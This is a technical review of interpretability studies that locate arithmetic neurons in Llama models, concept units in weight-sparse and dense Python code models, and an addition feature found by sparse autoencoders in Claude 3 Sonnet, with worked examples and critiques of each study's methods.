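| Word problem | Ana has 17 stamps and buys 25 more. Her total is | `42` |
| Python | `print(17 + 25)  # prints` | `42` |

The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. All three store each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so they predict the whole answer in one step and the researchers can study only the last position in the prompt. Longer answers take several predictions, and the models might compute them differently.

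The search had five steps:

1. For each operation and format, they collected 200 prompts that the model answered correctly, with as many different answers as possible. They used 100 to rank the neurons and kept the other 100 for testing.
2. They trained a probe on each layer to read the answer from the model's internal state. In the 8B model, its accuracy first passed 50 per cent at layer 19 in all three formats. They searched from layer 16 onwards.
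3. They used attribution patching, a fast approximation, to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer.
4. They ranked the shortlisted neurons by exact activation patching and kept the top 200 per layer.
5. In each layer, they compared the lists for the three formats and took the neurons that appeared in all of them.

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every neuron and every prompt. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so testing 16 layers on 100 prompts would take about 23 million runs for each operation and format. The shortlist reduces this to 3.2 million. Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect from the gradient, much like Han and colleagues' score:

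IE ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a

Here a_clean is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, a_corrupt is its activation on the other prompt, and m is the indirect-effect score. If the activations are 2 and 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. This assumes the effect grows at the same rate from 2 to 5. If the effect levelled off once the activation reached 3, the true value would be only 0.1. Exact patching corrects such errors, but only for neurons that the approximation put on the shortlist.

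Naganna and colleagues shortlisted neurons by their average score plus one standard deviation. They say that this favours consistent neurons, but adding the standard deviation favours inconsistent ones. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.7, while a steadier neuron with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores only 0.6. This probably matters little because the shortlist had 2,000 places per layer, and the final ranking used the plain average.

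To compare the lists, they divided the number of neurons on all three by the number on at least one (the Jaccard similarity). The overlap was highest for lists of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined for longer lists, so the three formats share more of their highest-ranked neurons. The overlap is far beyond chance. If each list held 200 random neurons per layer, we would expect fewer than one neuron in the whole model to appear on all three, but the shared set for addition that Naganna and colleagues later labelled has 784.

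Studying only correct answers makes it easier to see how a model succeeds, but the sample may be unrepresentative. The 1B model solved only 21.0 per cent of the multiplication problems when they were written as equations, compared with 48.2 per cent as word problems and 73.3 per cent as Python. Its equation neurons for multiplication were therefore identified from the minority of problems it solved in that format. The two larger models also did best at multiplication in Python, with the 8B model answering 96.9 per cent correctly.

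### Keeping only the shared neurons, or removing them

A set of neurons is sufficient for a task if the model can still do the task with only those neurons working normally. The set is necessary if the model fails the task without it. Neither property implies the other, because the model may manage without a sufficient set if other neurons can do the same job, and a necessary set may work only in combination with other neurons.

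Naganna and colleagues tested sufficiency by keeping the shared neurons and replacing all other neurons from layer 16 onwards with their averages over arithmetic prompts. To test necessity, they replaced only the shared neurons. They measured both results with a faithfulness score, which starts from the normalised logit of the correct answer:

nl = logit of the correct answer / highest logit of any token

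Faithfulness = (nl_circuit − nl_bad) / (nl_good − nl_bad)

nl_good comes from the intact model, nl_bad from a model with every attention head and neuron set to its average, and nl_circuit from the model under test. If the correct answer has a logit of 18 and the highest logit is 20, nl_circuit is 18 / 20, or 0.9. If nl_good is 1 and nl_bad is 0.4, faithfulness is (0.9 - 0.4) / (1 - 0.4), or about 0.83.

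In that example, the model gives the wrong answer because another token has a higher logit. A faithfulness of 0.83 therefore doesn't mean that 83 per cent of the answers are correct. The same caution applies to the faithfulness of 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues reported for their circuit, which included the important attention heads.

The baseline is also low, because the "bad" model has lost everything, including its attention heads and early layers, while the tested models keep both. Even a model with all its late neurons averaged could score above zero, so comparing with random neurons is more informative than the score alone.

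The shared neurons did much better than the same number of random neurons. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the intact model when the researchers compared lists of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it rose more gradually. In the knockout test, removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing a random set of the same size had little effect. The two smaller models showed the same trends.

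Naganna and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are necessary and sufficient within the late feed-forward blocks. This conclusion doesn't cover the attention blocks, which still have to find the two numbers in the story or the Python line and bring them to the last position. They could do this in completely different ways for each format without affecting the finding.

### Moving activations from a solved problem to a failed one

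A model sometimes solves a problem in one format and fails it in another. For example, it might get 17 × 23 right in Python but wrong as an equation. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. They tried this on up to 600 pairs for each operation and direction.

When they copied activations into equations, most of the errors disappeared:

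| Copied from | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Over 97% corrected | 80–85% | Variable, and lower with longer lists |
| Word problems | Over 97% corrected | 80–85% | About 90% |

For addition and subtraction, lists of about 50 neurons per layer were enough. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing. The division results are less reliable because whole-number division gives few distinct answers, only about 96 among the 200 equations and about 163 in each of the other formats.

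The researchers also describe a mismatched control, in which the copied activations come from a different problem, such as 12 × 31 = 372. If the neurons carry the answer, the model should output 372. If it outputs 391, the transfer only helped the model do its own calculation. In their discussion, the researchers give results for the matched and random conditions but unfortunately not for this one, which would show what the neurons contribute.

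Naganna and colleagues infer that failures come from different activations in shared neurons, not from the use of different neurons. I think the experiment supports only part of this. In the Python run, the model has already computed 391 by the late layers, so copying activations from that run may simply copy the answer. A high success rate shows that the model can use the same neurons to output an answer in either format, but not why the equation run failed. An attention head might have copied the wrong number to the last position, in which case the late neurons would have processed wrong inputs correctly. Copying activations only from layers 16 to 18, before the probe can reliably decode the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

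### Whether a neuron keeps its label

The shared neurons might still do different things in different formats. Naganna and colleagues therefore applied the pattern labels separately to equations, word problems and Python. They grouped the labels into families, such as "range of an operand" or "remainder of the result", and a neuron could belong to several. For Llama-3-8B, they compared the share of neurons with exactly the same families in all three formats with the share expected if the labels were shuffled:

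| Operation | Same families in all formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is real, but for three of the four operations, most neurons gain or lose at least one family when the format changes. For addition, the label "range of an operand" appeared 167 times with equations and 175 times with word problems, but only 96 times with Python.

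Partial agreement was higher, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.75 between pairs of formats. But some families are so common that shuffled labels also agree quite often. For multiplication, the similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.57 expected by chance.

Some of these changes may come from the threshold. A neuron that matches a pattern at 0.61 in equations and 0.59 in Python loses the label even though its behaviour has hardly changed. Publishing the scores would be more useful than only the labels. Many neurons never got a label, including 190 of the 784 shared addition neurons.

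### Twenty-eight neurons for sums and calendars

The arithmetic can be even less visible than in a word problem. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of its internal state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often answered 14 or, oddly, 114.

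They chose neurons by what they write, not by what activates them. First they trained a method to find a small set of directions in the residual stream after layer 18 that controls the answer. Then they measured how much of each neuron's value vector lies along those directions:

ω = length of the part along the answer directions / length of the whole vector

For example, for a value vector (3, 4) and a single answer direction along the first axis, ω is 3 / 5 = 0.6. Feucht and colleagues kept neurons with ω above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye from the distribution for addition. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. These 28 included all the neurons in the sets for months, weekdays and hours, except one outlying neuron for hours.

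They then zeroed either these neurons or all the others in layer 18 (the calendar rows cover questions that add at most one full cycle):

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

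Removing these 28 neurons lowered the addition score by 70 points, while removing more than 14,000 others lowered it by 8. The table has no column for 28 random neurons, but this comparison makes one hardly necessary. The other layers were intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons are sufficient only for layer 18's contribution.

Most of the extra errors on addition came from problems where both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold, which they set by eye, excluded some neurons that help with larger numbers.

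The neurons also mattered when the questions had new wording, though the results were less clear. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model scored 39.5 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent when the 28 neurons were zeroed and 20.3 per cent when only those 28 were kept. The rest of the layer therefore mattered at least as much here.

### Ends in 2, or part of a wave?

The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activations rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found similar periods in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that the models represent a number as positions on several circles, plus a straight line for its overall size, and add by rotating around the circles.

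On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Circles with longer periods help distinguish 12 from 22.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied individual neurons mainly in GPT-J. Exact patching of all its neurons would have taken too much computation, so they used attribution patching. When they kept just 1 per cent of the neurons and set the rest to their averages, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. They approximated those neurons' inputs with waves based on the two numbers and their sum, which worked about 75 per cent as well as the real values. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two rotations, so this part of their account remains a hypothesis.

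The wave account offers another description of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled by digit. For example, a neuron's activation could follow a wave with a period of 10, so that it is 1 when the sum ends in 2, 0.81 when it ends in 1 or 3, and 0.31 when it ends in 0 or 4. If sums with each last digit are equally common, the tenth of prompts that activate the neuron most all end in 2, so it gets a perfect score for "result ends in 2". But that label leaves out its strong response to sums ending in 1 or 3 and its negative activations for sums ending in 5 through 9.

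Another experiment by Du and colleagues fits the wave account quite well. They tried to change the last digit of the model's answer by zeroing the 50 most important neurons for the original digit and setting the 50 most important neurons for the new digit to their typical values. This worked 81 per cent of the time on average. Changing a final 0 to 1 or 9 worked over 93 per cent of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 30 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues suggest a link to circular representations but did not test it.

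Some single neurons have a fairly clear role. Feucht and colleagues found one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Zeroing only those two made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number of the wrong parity, so "parity of the sum" is a reasonable label for the pair, at least on these tasks.

### Naming a set of neurons

These experiments support labeling a set of neurons better than they support labeling each neuron in it. Du and colleagues' 320 neurons are clearly essential for addition in Llama3-8B, but most of them didn't match any pattern the researchers tried. In the three-format study, the set works across equations, word problems and Python, but many individual neurons change labels.

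A name for a set of neurons should include the computation and the test conditions. "Neurons in Llama-3-8B's late layers that help produce short answers to addition problems" is clumsy but accurate. Nikankin and colleagues found that the same set does not serve every operation, so "the arithmetic neurons" is misleading.

The number of neurons identified as arithmetic neurons depends heavily on the method. Feucht and colleagues chose 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Shilov and colleagues identified a set of eight for addition in the same model. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Du and colleagues worked with 320 neurons, and Naganna and colleagues labelled 784. These counts don't contradict one another, because each team used a different search and test, but none of them is the true number of addition neurons.

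None of the five studies used a model trained mainly on code, and the Python prompts only test calculating a result, which is a small part of what such a model does. A useful next test would remove the shared addition neurons and have the model complete calls such as `np.sum(xs)`, which requires no adding. If accuracy on those calls also fell, "addition neurons" would be too narrow a name.

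## Concept neurons in a small transformer trained only on Python

The arithmetic studies searched ordinary models for the relevant neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers on Python while keeping most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Researchers later searched one of these models for units that respond to Python concepts, including arithmetic operators.

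### Training with most weights at zero

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels. After every training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a row held 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 and the limit was two weights, the algorithm would keep only 0.9 and 0.3. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. The limit decreased gradually, usually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

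Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting a model's connections discourages superposition. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero at each point in the network.

The training text was Python code generated by two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. To test the trained models, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the context determines which of two continuations is correct. None involves arithmetic. The closest are two that test notation, where the model must choose `==` for a condition or `=` for an assignment.

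### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and channels) that could do this with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. They mean-ablated every other node, replacing its activation with its average over the training text.

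The resulting circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. For `print('hello`, it works like this:

1. The tokenizer treats `('` as one token. In the first feed-forward block, neuron 985 is positive on both `('` and `("`, so it detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Neuron 460 is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign gives the type.
2. When the string is due to end, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening token. It then copies the second signal to the current position.
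3. A positive value there raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`. Here the value is negative, so the model closes with a single quotation mark.

Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, while ablating only the circuit severely harmed it. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary models can have compact circuits too. Averaged over the tasks, however, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python about equally well.

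The researchers also checked whether the nodes kept their meaning on ordinary code. Some did, such as a channel that the attention head writes to, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this channel as a particularly clean example, and other nodes had additional meanings.

A second circuit, from a different sparse model, counts how deeply a list is nested. One channel stores the depth as the average of an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 80 tokens give only 0.025. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The full model, with nothing removed, did so, which is better evidence for the circuit than a diagram alone. Similarly capable dense models made the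 same mistake.

### The price of a readable model

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

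Many neurons also end up dead. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data about model internals, has a page for neuron 5595 in layer 6 of one of OpenAI's sparse Python models. The page is based on 16,384 prompts and lists no known activations. Neuronpedia also publishes automatic labels for this model's neurons, but warns researchers to be careful with them because nobody has fully validated the work.

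*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits may not reflect what the model computes. Gao and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that mean ablation is a less demanding test than resampling ablation and that their circuits did much worse under resampling ablation in early experiments.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. Then they restored the weight only where the function returned true. If setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.0010 and the partial restoration removes 0.0009 of that, the description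 recovers 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the function returns false should recover very little.

In OpenAI's sparse code model, 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what it does.

### Keeping whatever stays active

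In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) searched one of the sparse models for 106 Python concepts. According to OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, this is the model used to study the bracket-counting circuit, not the string-closing circuit.

Wilam's "neurons" are the 2,048 coordinates of each feed-forward block's output, not hidden-layer neurons, so "coordinates" is a better name here. Each coordinate is the sum of the contributions from all the hidden-layer neurons connected to it, which should be few in a weight-sparse model.

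The concepts are 43 types of syntax, such as `for` loops and imports, and 63 built-in names, such as `len` and `int`. The search tries to vary everything except the concept:

1. Combine a type of syntax with a built-in name, and generate 50 short programs that contain both. Take the variable names from finance, biology, gaming, physics or online shopping. Put the code at the top level, in a function or in a class, sometimes with unrelated statements around it.
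2. Run the model and record every coordinate at the last token of the program.
3. Count a coordinate as active if its absolute value exceeds a threshold, and keep it if it is active in enough of the 50 programs. The strictest setting requires 80 per cent.
4. For a type of syntax, keep only the coordinates that pass with every built-in name. For a built-in name, keep those that pass with every type of syntax.

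Here is the idea applied to a plus sign, with four invented coordinates:

| Line | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total = price + 3` | active | active | active | active |
| `mass = m1 + m2` | active | – | active | active |
| `n = len(xs) + 1` | active | active | active | active |
| `name = first + last` | active | – | – | active |

Coordinate B responds to numerals, which appear next to only some of the plus signs, so the intersection correctly excludes it. Only A, which responds to the plus sign, and D, which responds to assignments, remain. D remains because every line contains an assignment, so adding a line such as `print(a + b)` would exclude it.

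C is the most interesting of the four for finding mathematical content because it is the only one that distinguishes arithmetic from other uses of the plus sign. It responds to adding numbers but is inactive on the last line, where Python joins two pieces of text, so the search discards it. Dropping that line from the test would keep C, which means researchers have to decide whether the concept is "plus sign" or "numerical addition" before generating the programs.

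The intersection requires very high recall on the chosen programs but doesn't measure precision, so a coordinate that is active on all Python code passes the test for every concept.

A coordinate has to reach 80 per cent recall separately for each built-in name, which is stricter than reaching it once overall. Wilam generated 63,800 programs from 1,276 combinations, or about 30 built-in names per type of syntax. (The paper gives 1,276 as the product of 43 and 63, but that product is 2,709, so the search covered fewer than half of the possible combinations.) A coordinate that is active on a random 85 per cent of programs has an 88 per cent chance of passing with one built-in name, but only about a 2 per cent chance of passing with all 30.

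### What was left after removing the keyword

All 106 concepts kept at least one coordinate at all nine settings that Wilam tried. The paper treats this as evidence of dedicated circuitry, since random sets of active coordinates would have almost nothing in common. But the model's activations aren't random, and a few coordinates active on nearly all code would produce the same result. A better comparison would intersect the active coordinates of equally many programs that share no particular concept.

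A second test is more convincing. For 58 of the concepts, Wilam wrote "checker" programs that contain the keyword without the construct. For `break`, these include a comment, a string and the variable name `breakdown_count`. Coordinates that respond to the construct but not to the bare keyword count as "concept-only". These are the totals in layer 5 at the strictest setting:

| Group | Concepts | Concept-only | Also active for the keyword | Total |
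|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line statements (`import`, `break` and similar) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Other syntax with keywords (`for`, `if` and similar) | 18 | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Built-in names | 34 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Wilam reports that 62.5 per cent of the coordinates for one-line statements are concept-only, but that is 10 out of 16, spread over six concepts. The built-in names average about one coordinate each. If the total counts a coordinate once for every concept it is linked to, most of the 36 could be the same coordinate, counted repeatedly because it is active on everything.

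The pattern was weaker but still present at the lowest activation threshold, which includes many more coordinates. The concept-only share in the same layer was 30.4 per cent for one-line statements and 9.0 per cent for the other syntax.

Wilam also found that the six one-line statements (`import`, `from ... import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`) have similar sets of coordinates, and suggests that the model groups them because none needs an indented body. Some of this similarity might arise because Wilam read the activations at the last token of each program, which can be very close to a `break` but is separated from a `for` by the loop's body.

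### Operators, `int` and a missing check

Four of the concepts that the paper names are mathematical:

| Concept | Example | Did it get checker programs? |
|---|---|---|
| BinOp, an operator between two values | `price + 3` | No |
| AugAssign, an update in place | `total += 3` | No |
| Compare | `total < 3` | No |
| `int`, the built-in name | `int(text)` | Yes |

BinOp covers addition, multiplication and every other operator of this kind, so a BinOp coordinate isn't specific to addition. `int` is the name of a type, not a numeral such as `3`. Like the other built-in names in the test, it had no concept-only coordinates in layer 5 at the strictest setting, so no coordinate there separates whole numbers from the word `int`.

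Wilam did not write checker programs for the three kinds of operator because they have no distinctive keyword, and concludes that their coordinates must represent the concept itself. This doesn't follow, because every BinOp contains an operator symbol and a coordinate could respond to the symbol alone. The comment `# price + tax` and the string `"a + b"` would have been natural checkers, since both contain the symbol but no BinOp.

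The paper does not report how many coordinates the operators share with one another or with `int`. Even a large overlap would be hard to interpret without checkers, because coordinates active on all code would appear in every set. Reading only the last token could also miss a coordinate that responds strongly to the plus sign but is inactive by the end of the program.

Wilam recorded activations and did not intervene, so the study can't show whether the model uses any of these coordinates. A coordinate's absence from an operator's set wouldn't show much either, because an intersection over varied programs would discard neurons that help with only some additions. Nikankin and colleagues found such neurons in the arithmetic experiments, including some that help only when the result falls in a certain range.

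### The same search in ordinary code models

A second paper, Wilam's *What, Where, and How* (2026), applied the method to two dense code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, in Python and Rust. The step that removes inconsistent coordinates removed none, because every coordinate that exceeded the threshold did so in every variation of a program. Wilam takes this to mean that the remaining coordinates are reliable concept detectors. They might instead be active all the time, in which case only the comparison with checker programs is filtering out unrelated coordinates.

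Some findings from the sparse model also held in the two dense models, Qwen and DeepSeek. The six one-line statements again behaved alike, and the constructs with the largest concept-only shares were broadly the same in both dense models (a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python). In Qwen, the one-line statements had a much larger share than other syntax (31.4 against 9.0 per cent), but in DeepSeek the shares were similar (14.4 and 15.1 per cent). The strongest concept-specific signal appeared around layer 19 of Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of DeepSeek, so a researcher can't assume that a layer identified in one model is the right one to examine in another.

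This time Wilam included an ablation test, for Python in Qwen. The figures below are changes in the log-probability of the correct token on programs with the construct, relative to the change on checker programs. A value of −0.054 means the probability fell about 5 per cent more on programs with the construct.

| Construct | Coordinates zeroed | Concept-only set | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
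| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

None of the seven constructs is mathematical. Wilam counts the first four as clear passes and the next two as marginal. `break` fails because random coordinates had a larger selective effect. The effects are small even for the passes, and sets of fewer than about 20 coordinates had no measurable effect.

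### Replacing yes or no with a score

In a third paper, *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) dropped the intersection and studied all 147,456 real hidden-layer neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a dense code model. A neuron's score for a construct is its average activation on that construct minus its average on the same token in other roles, divided by the neuron's normal spread. If a neuron averages 1.8 on `for` loops and 0.8 on the word `for` elsewhere, and its normal spread is 0.5, it scores 2.

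This would include coordinate C from the plus-sign example. A neuron that activates at 4 on the 60 per cent of plus signs that add numbers, and at zero on the rest, averages 2.4 and could rank near the top, but the intersection would exclude it.

The score still depends on the choice of programs. When Wilam changed the mix of features such as variable names and nesting, the scores typically moved more than twice as far as when the generator drew new programs with the same mix. A list of "addition neurons" made this way would probably change with the share of programs that add numbers rather than join text.

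For each construct, Wilam then zeroed the top 5 per cent of neurons (7,373). For 14 of the 16 constructs that could be tested, this raised the loss more than zeroing random sets of neurons did on average, across 200 sets. The median difference was 0.40 by the end of the main training run. This is much better evidence than the first paper's activations, and it comes from an ordinary dense model. But many constructs tend to share the selected neurons, so the result is much better evidence that these neurons matter for a construct such as `try` than that they are specific to it.

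## A dictionary feature for functions that add numbers

Many of the constructs that Wilam tested in OpenCoder-1.5B share their top neurons, as we would expect from superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition without changing the model. It is a second, much simpler network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few components, called dictionary features. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a dictionary feature that is active on Python functions that add numbers, even when the functions have meaningless names such as `bar`.

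### From activations to dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes a vector x of the model's activations and computes an activation for each dictionary feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ holds the encoder weights of feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. The second layer, the decoder, uses these activations to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

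The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction, and c is another constant. Training minimises the average of this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, so the network learns to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

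Suppose a layer has two neurons and an activation vector of (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The first two together can rebuild the vector with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third. If the model represents an equation with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the equation has its own dictionary feature, although each neuron carries only part of the representation.

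Superposition isn't the only reason neurons mix concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron activates for one context and 0.69 if it activates for two, so ordinary language-model training favours the mixed neuron. An autoencoder instead minimises squared error, which need not favour mixing. This argument, along with failed experiments, led Bricken and colleagues to give up on training models with sparse activations. Gao and colleagues later got more readable neurons by limiting the weights as well.

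### Functions called `foo`, `goo` and `bar`

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a general model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They built three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The addition feature is number 697189 in the smallest dictionary.

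It activates on the name of a function that adds, when the program calls it, and at the end of a function definition that performs addition. The most informative test uses a program like this one (with the arguments renamed):

```python
def foo(a, b):
    return a + b

def goo(a, b):
    return a * b

def bar(a, b):
    return foo(a, b)

result = bar(1, 2)
```

Here `bar` adds only because it calls `foo`, and the feature is active. In the second version, `bar` calls `goo`, and the feature is inactive. Both versions contain the same `+` and `*`, so the model must have computed which operation `bar` performs.

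Together with a simpler test, in which `bar` does the arithmetic itself, this rules out several rival explanations:

| What `bar` does | Feature | What this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a sum | Active | The feature needs the word "add" |
| Returns a product | Inactive | It responds to the name `bar`, or to any function |
| Calls `foo`, which adds | Active | It needs a plus sign inside the function itself |
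| Calls `goo`, which multiplies | Inactive | It responds to any plus sign earlier in the program |

This is good evidence that the feature represents functions that add, rather than the word "add". A test on a function with a misleading name, such as one called `add` that multiplies, could make the evidence stronger. Templeton and colleagues don't show that case, or one where the plus sign joins two pieces of text. A feature that was active on both numerical addition and joining text, as in `first + last`, would represent Python's plus operation, which is a slightly different concept from adding numbers.

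Another dictionary feature, for errors in code, has been tested more thoroughly. It was active on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero, so it doesn't only detect typos. No one has published similar tests of the addition feature in other programming languages or in prose, so we don't know whether it is active on "add the two totals" in a comment.

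### Changing the answer from 2 to 3

Templeton and colleagues then gave Claude a function that multiplies, called it with 1 and 2, and asked for the output. The unmodified model produced 2. They ran it again with the addition feature clamped (held fixed) at five times its highest observed activation. The model produced 3, along with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

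The arguments 1 and 2 make the result ambiguous, because 3 is both their sum and the next number when counting. The model's explanation supports addition, but the model wrote it after answering 3 and with the feature still clamped. Arguments of 4 and 7 would distinguish the possibilities better, because their product is 28, their sum is 11 and the next number is 8. Clamping several unrelated features equally strongly would show how often a disturbance of this size produces a wrong answer.

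A value five times the maximum is well outside the model's normal range, so the experiment shows what the feature can do, but not how much the model relies on it. When Claude had to execute code with an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence on the answer, which suggests that the model uses it. Switching the feature off when a function really adds would test this directly, but Templeton and colleagues report no such test. They did the equivalent for the code-error feature. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output that the program would have produced without the bug.

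### What a feature should pass before it gets a name

Seven months earlier, Bricken and colleagues had set a more demanding standard. They extracted 4,096 dictionary features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. The tests they used on it would also apply to a dictionary feature labelled "equation" that is supposed to respond to comments such as `# v = u + a * t`.

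If the equation label is precise, the feature should be active mostly on equations. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which the Arabic feature was active. It made up 25 per cent of the tokens with the weakest activations and 98 per cent of those with activations above 5. An equation feature might similarly respond strongly to the comment and weakly to `path = "scores.csv"`, in which case the label would fit its strong activations better than its weak ones.

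An equation feature should also be active on most equations, which is a test of recall. The Arabic feature was inactive on the prefix "al-" in five examples, where a second Arabic feature was active instead. An equation feature could be inactive on `# E = m * c**2` for the same reason, if another feature covers powers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a dictionary feature that is active only on apostrophes but not on all of them, so even "apostrophe" is too broad a label.

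The feature's effect on the output should match its label. If we remove the feature's contribution after `# v = u + a *`, the model should become less likely to predict `t`, and its predictions on code without equations should change little. Removing the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely. We need this test because an autoencoder learns from activations alone and could pick up a pattern in the text that the model never uses.

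The last test within a single model is to find the neuron whose activations correlate most closely with the feature's. For the Arabic feature, that neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so the dictionary isolated Arabic when no single neuron did. For an equation feature, the most correlated neuron might respond to equations, citations and dates. If it responded to equations as reliably as the feature did, the label could apply equally well to the neuron.

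Bricken and colleagues added a fifth test, for which they trained a second model on the same data from a different random start. They found a matching Arabic feature there, with a correlation of 0.91. The published evidence for the addition feature is thinner on nearly every count:

| Test | Arabic-script feature | Addition feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the concept | 81% of active tokens | Inactive on the multiplication examples |
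| On most of the concept | Some gaps; correlation of 0.74 with a score for Arabic script | Active on the addition examples, but no overall rate |
| Effect on the output | Removal makes Arabic tokens less likely | Forcing it on changes 2 to 3 |
| Nearest neuron | Responds to several languages | Not reported |
| Second model | Correlation of 0.91 | Not reported |

This comparison isn't entirely fair. Bricken and colleagues chose features for things that a simple rule could identify, such as Arabic characters. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably their more abstract features respond to a concept. But functions that add are easier to check than most abstract concepts, because a researcher could generate thousands of short functions, run them on random numbers, and label each one by whether it returns the sum.

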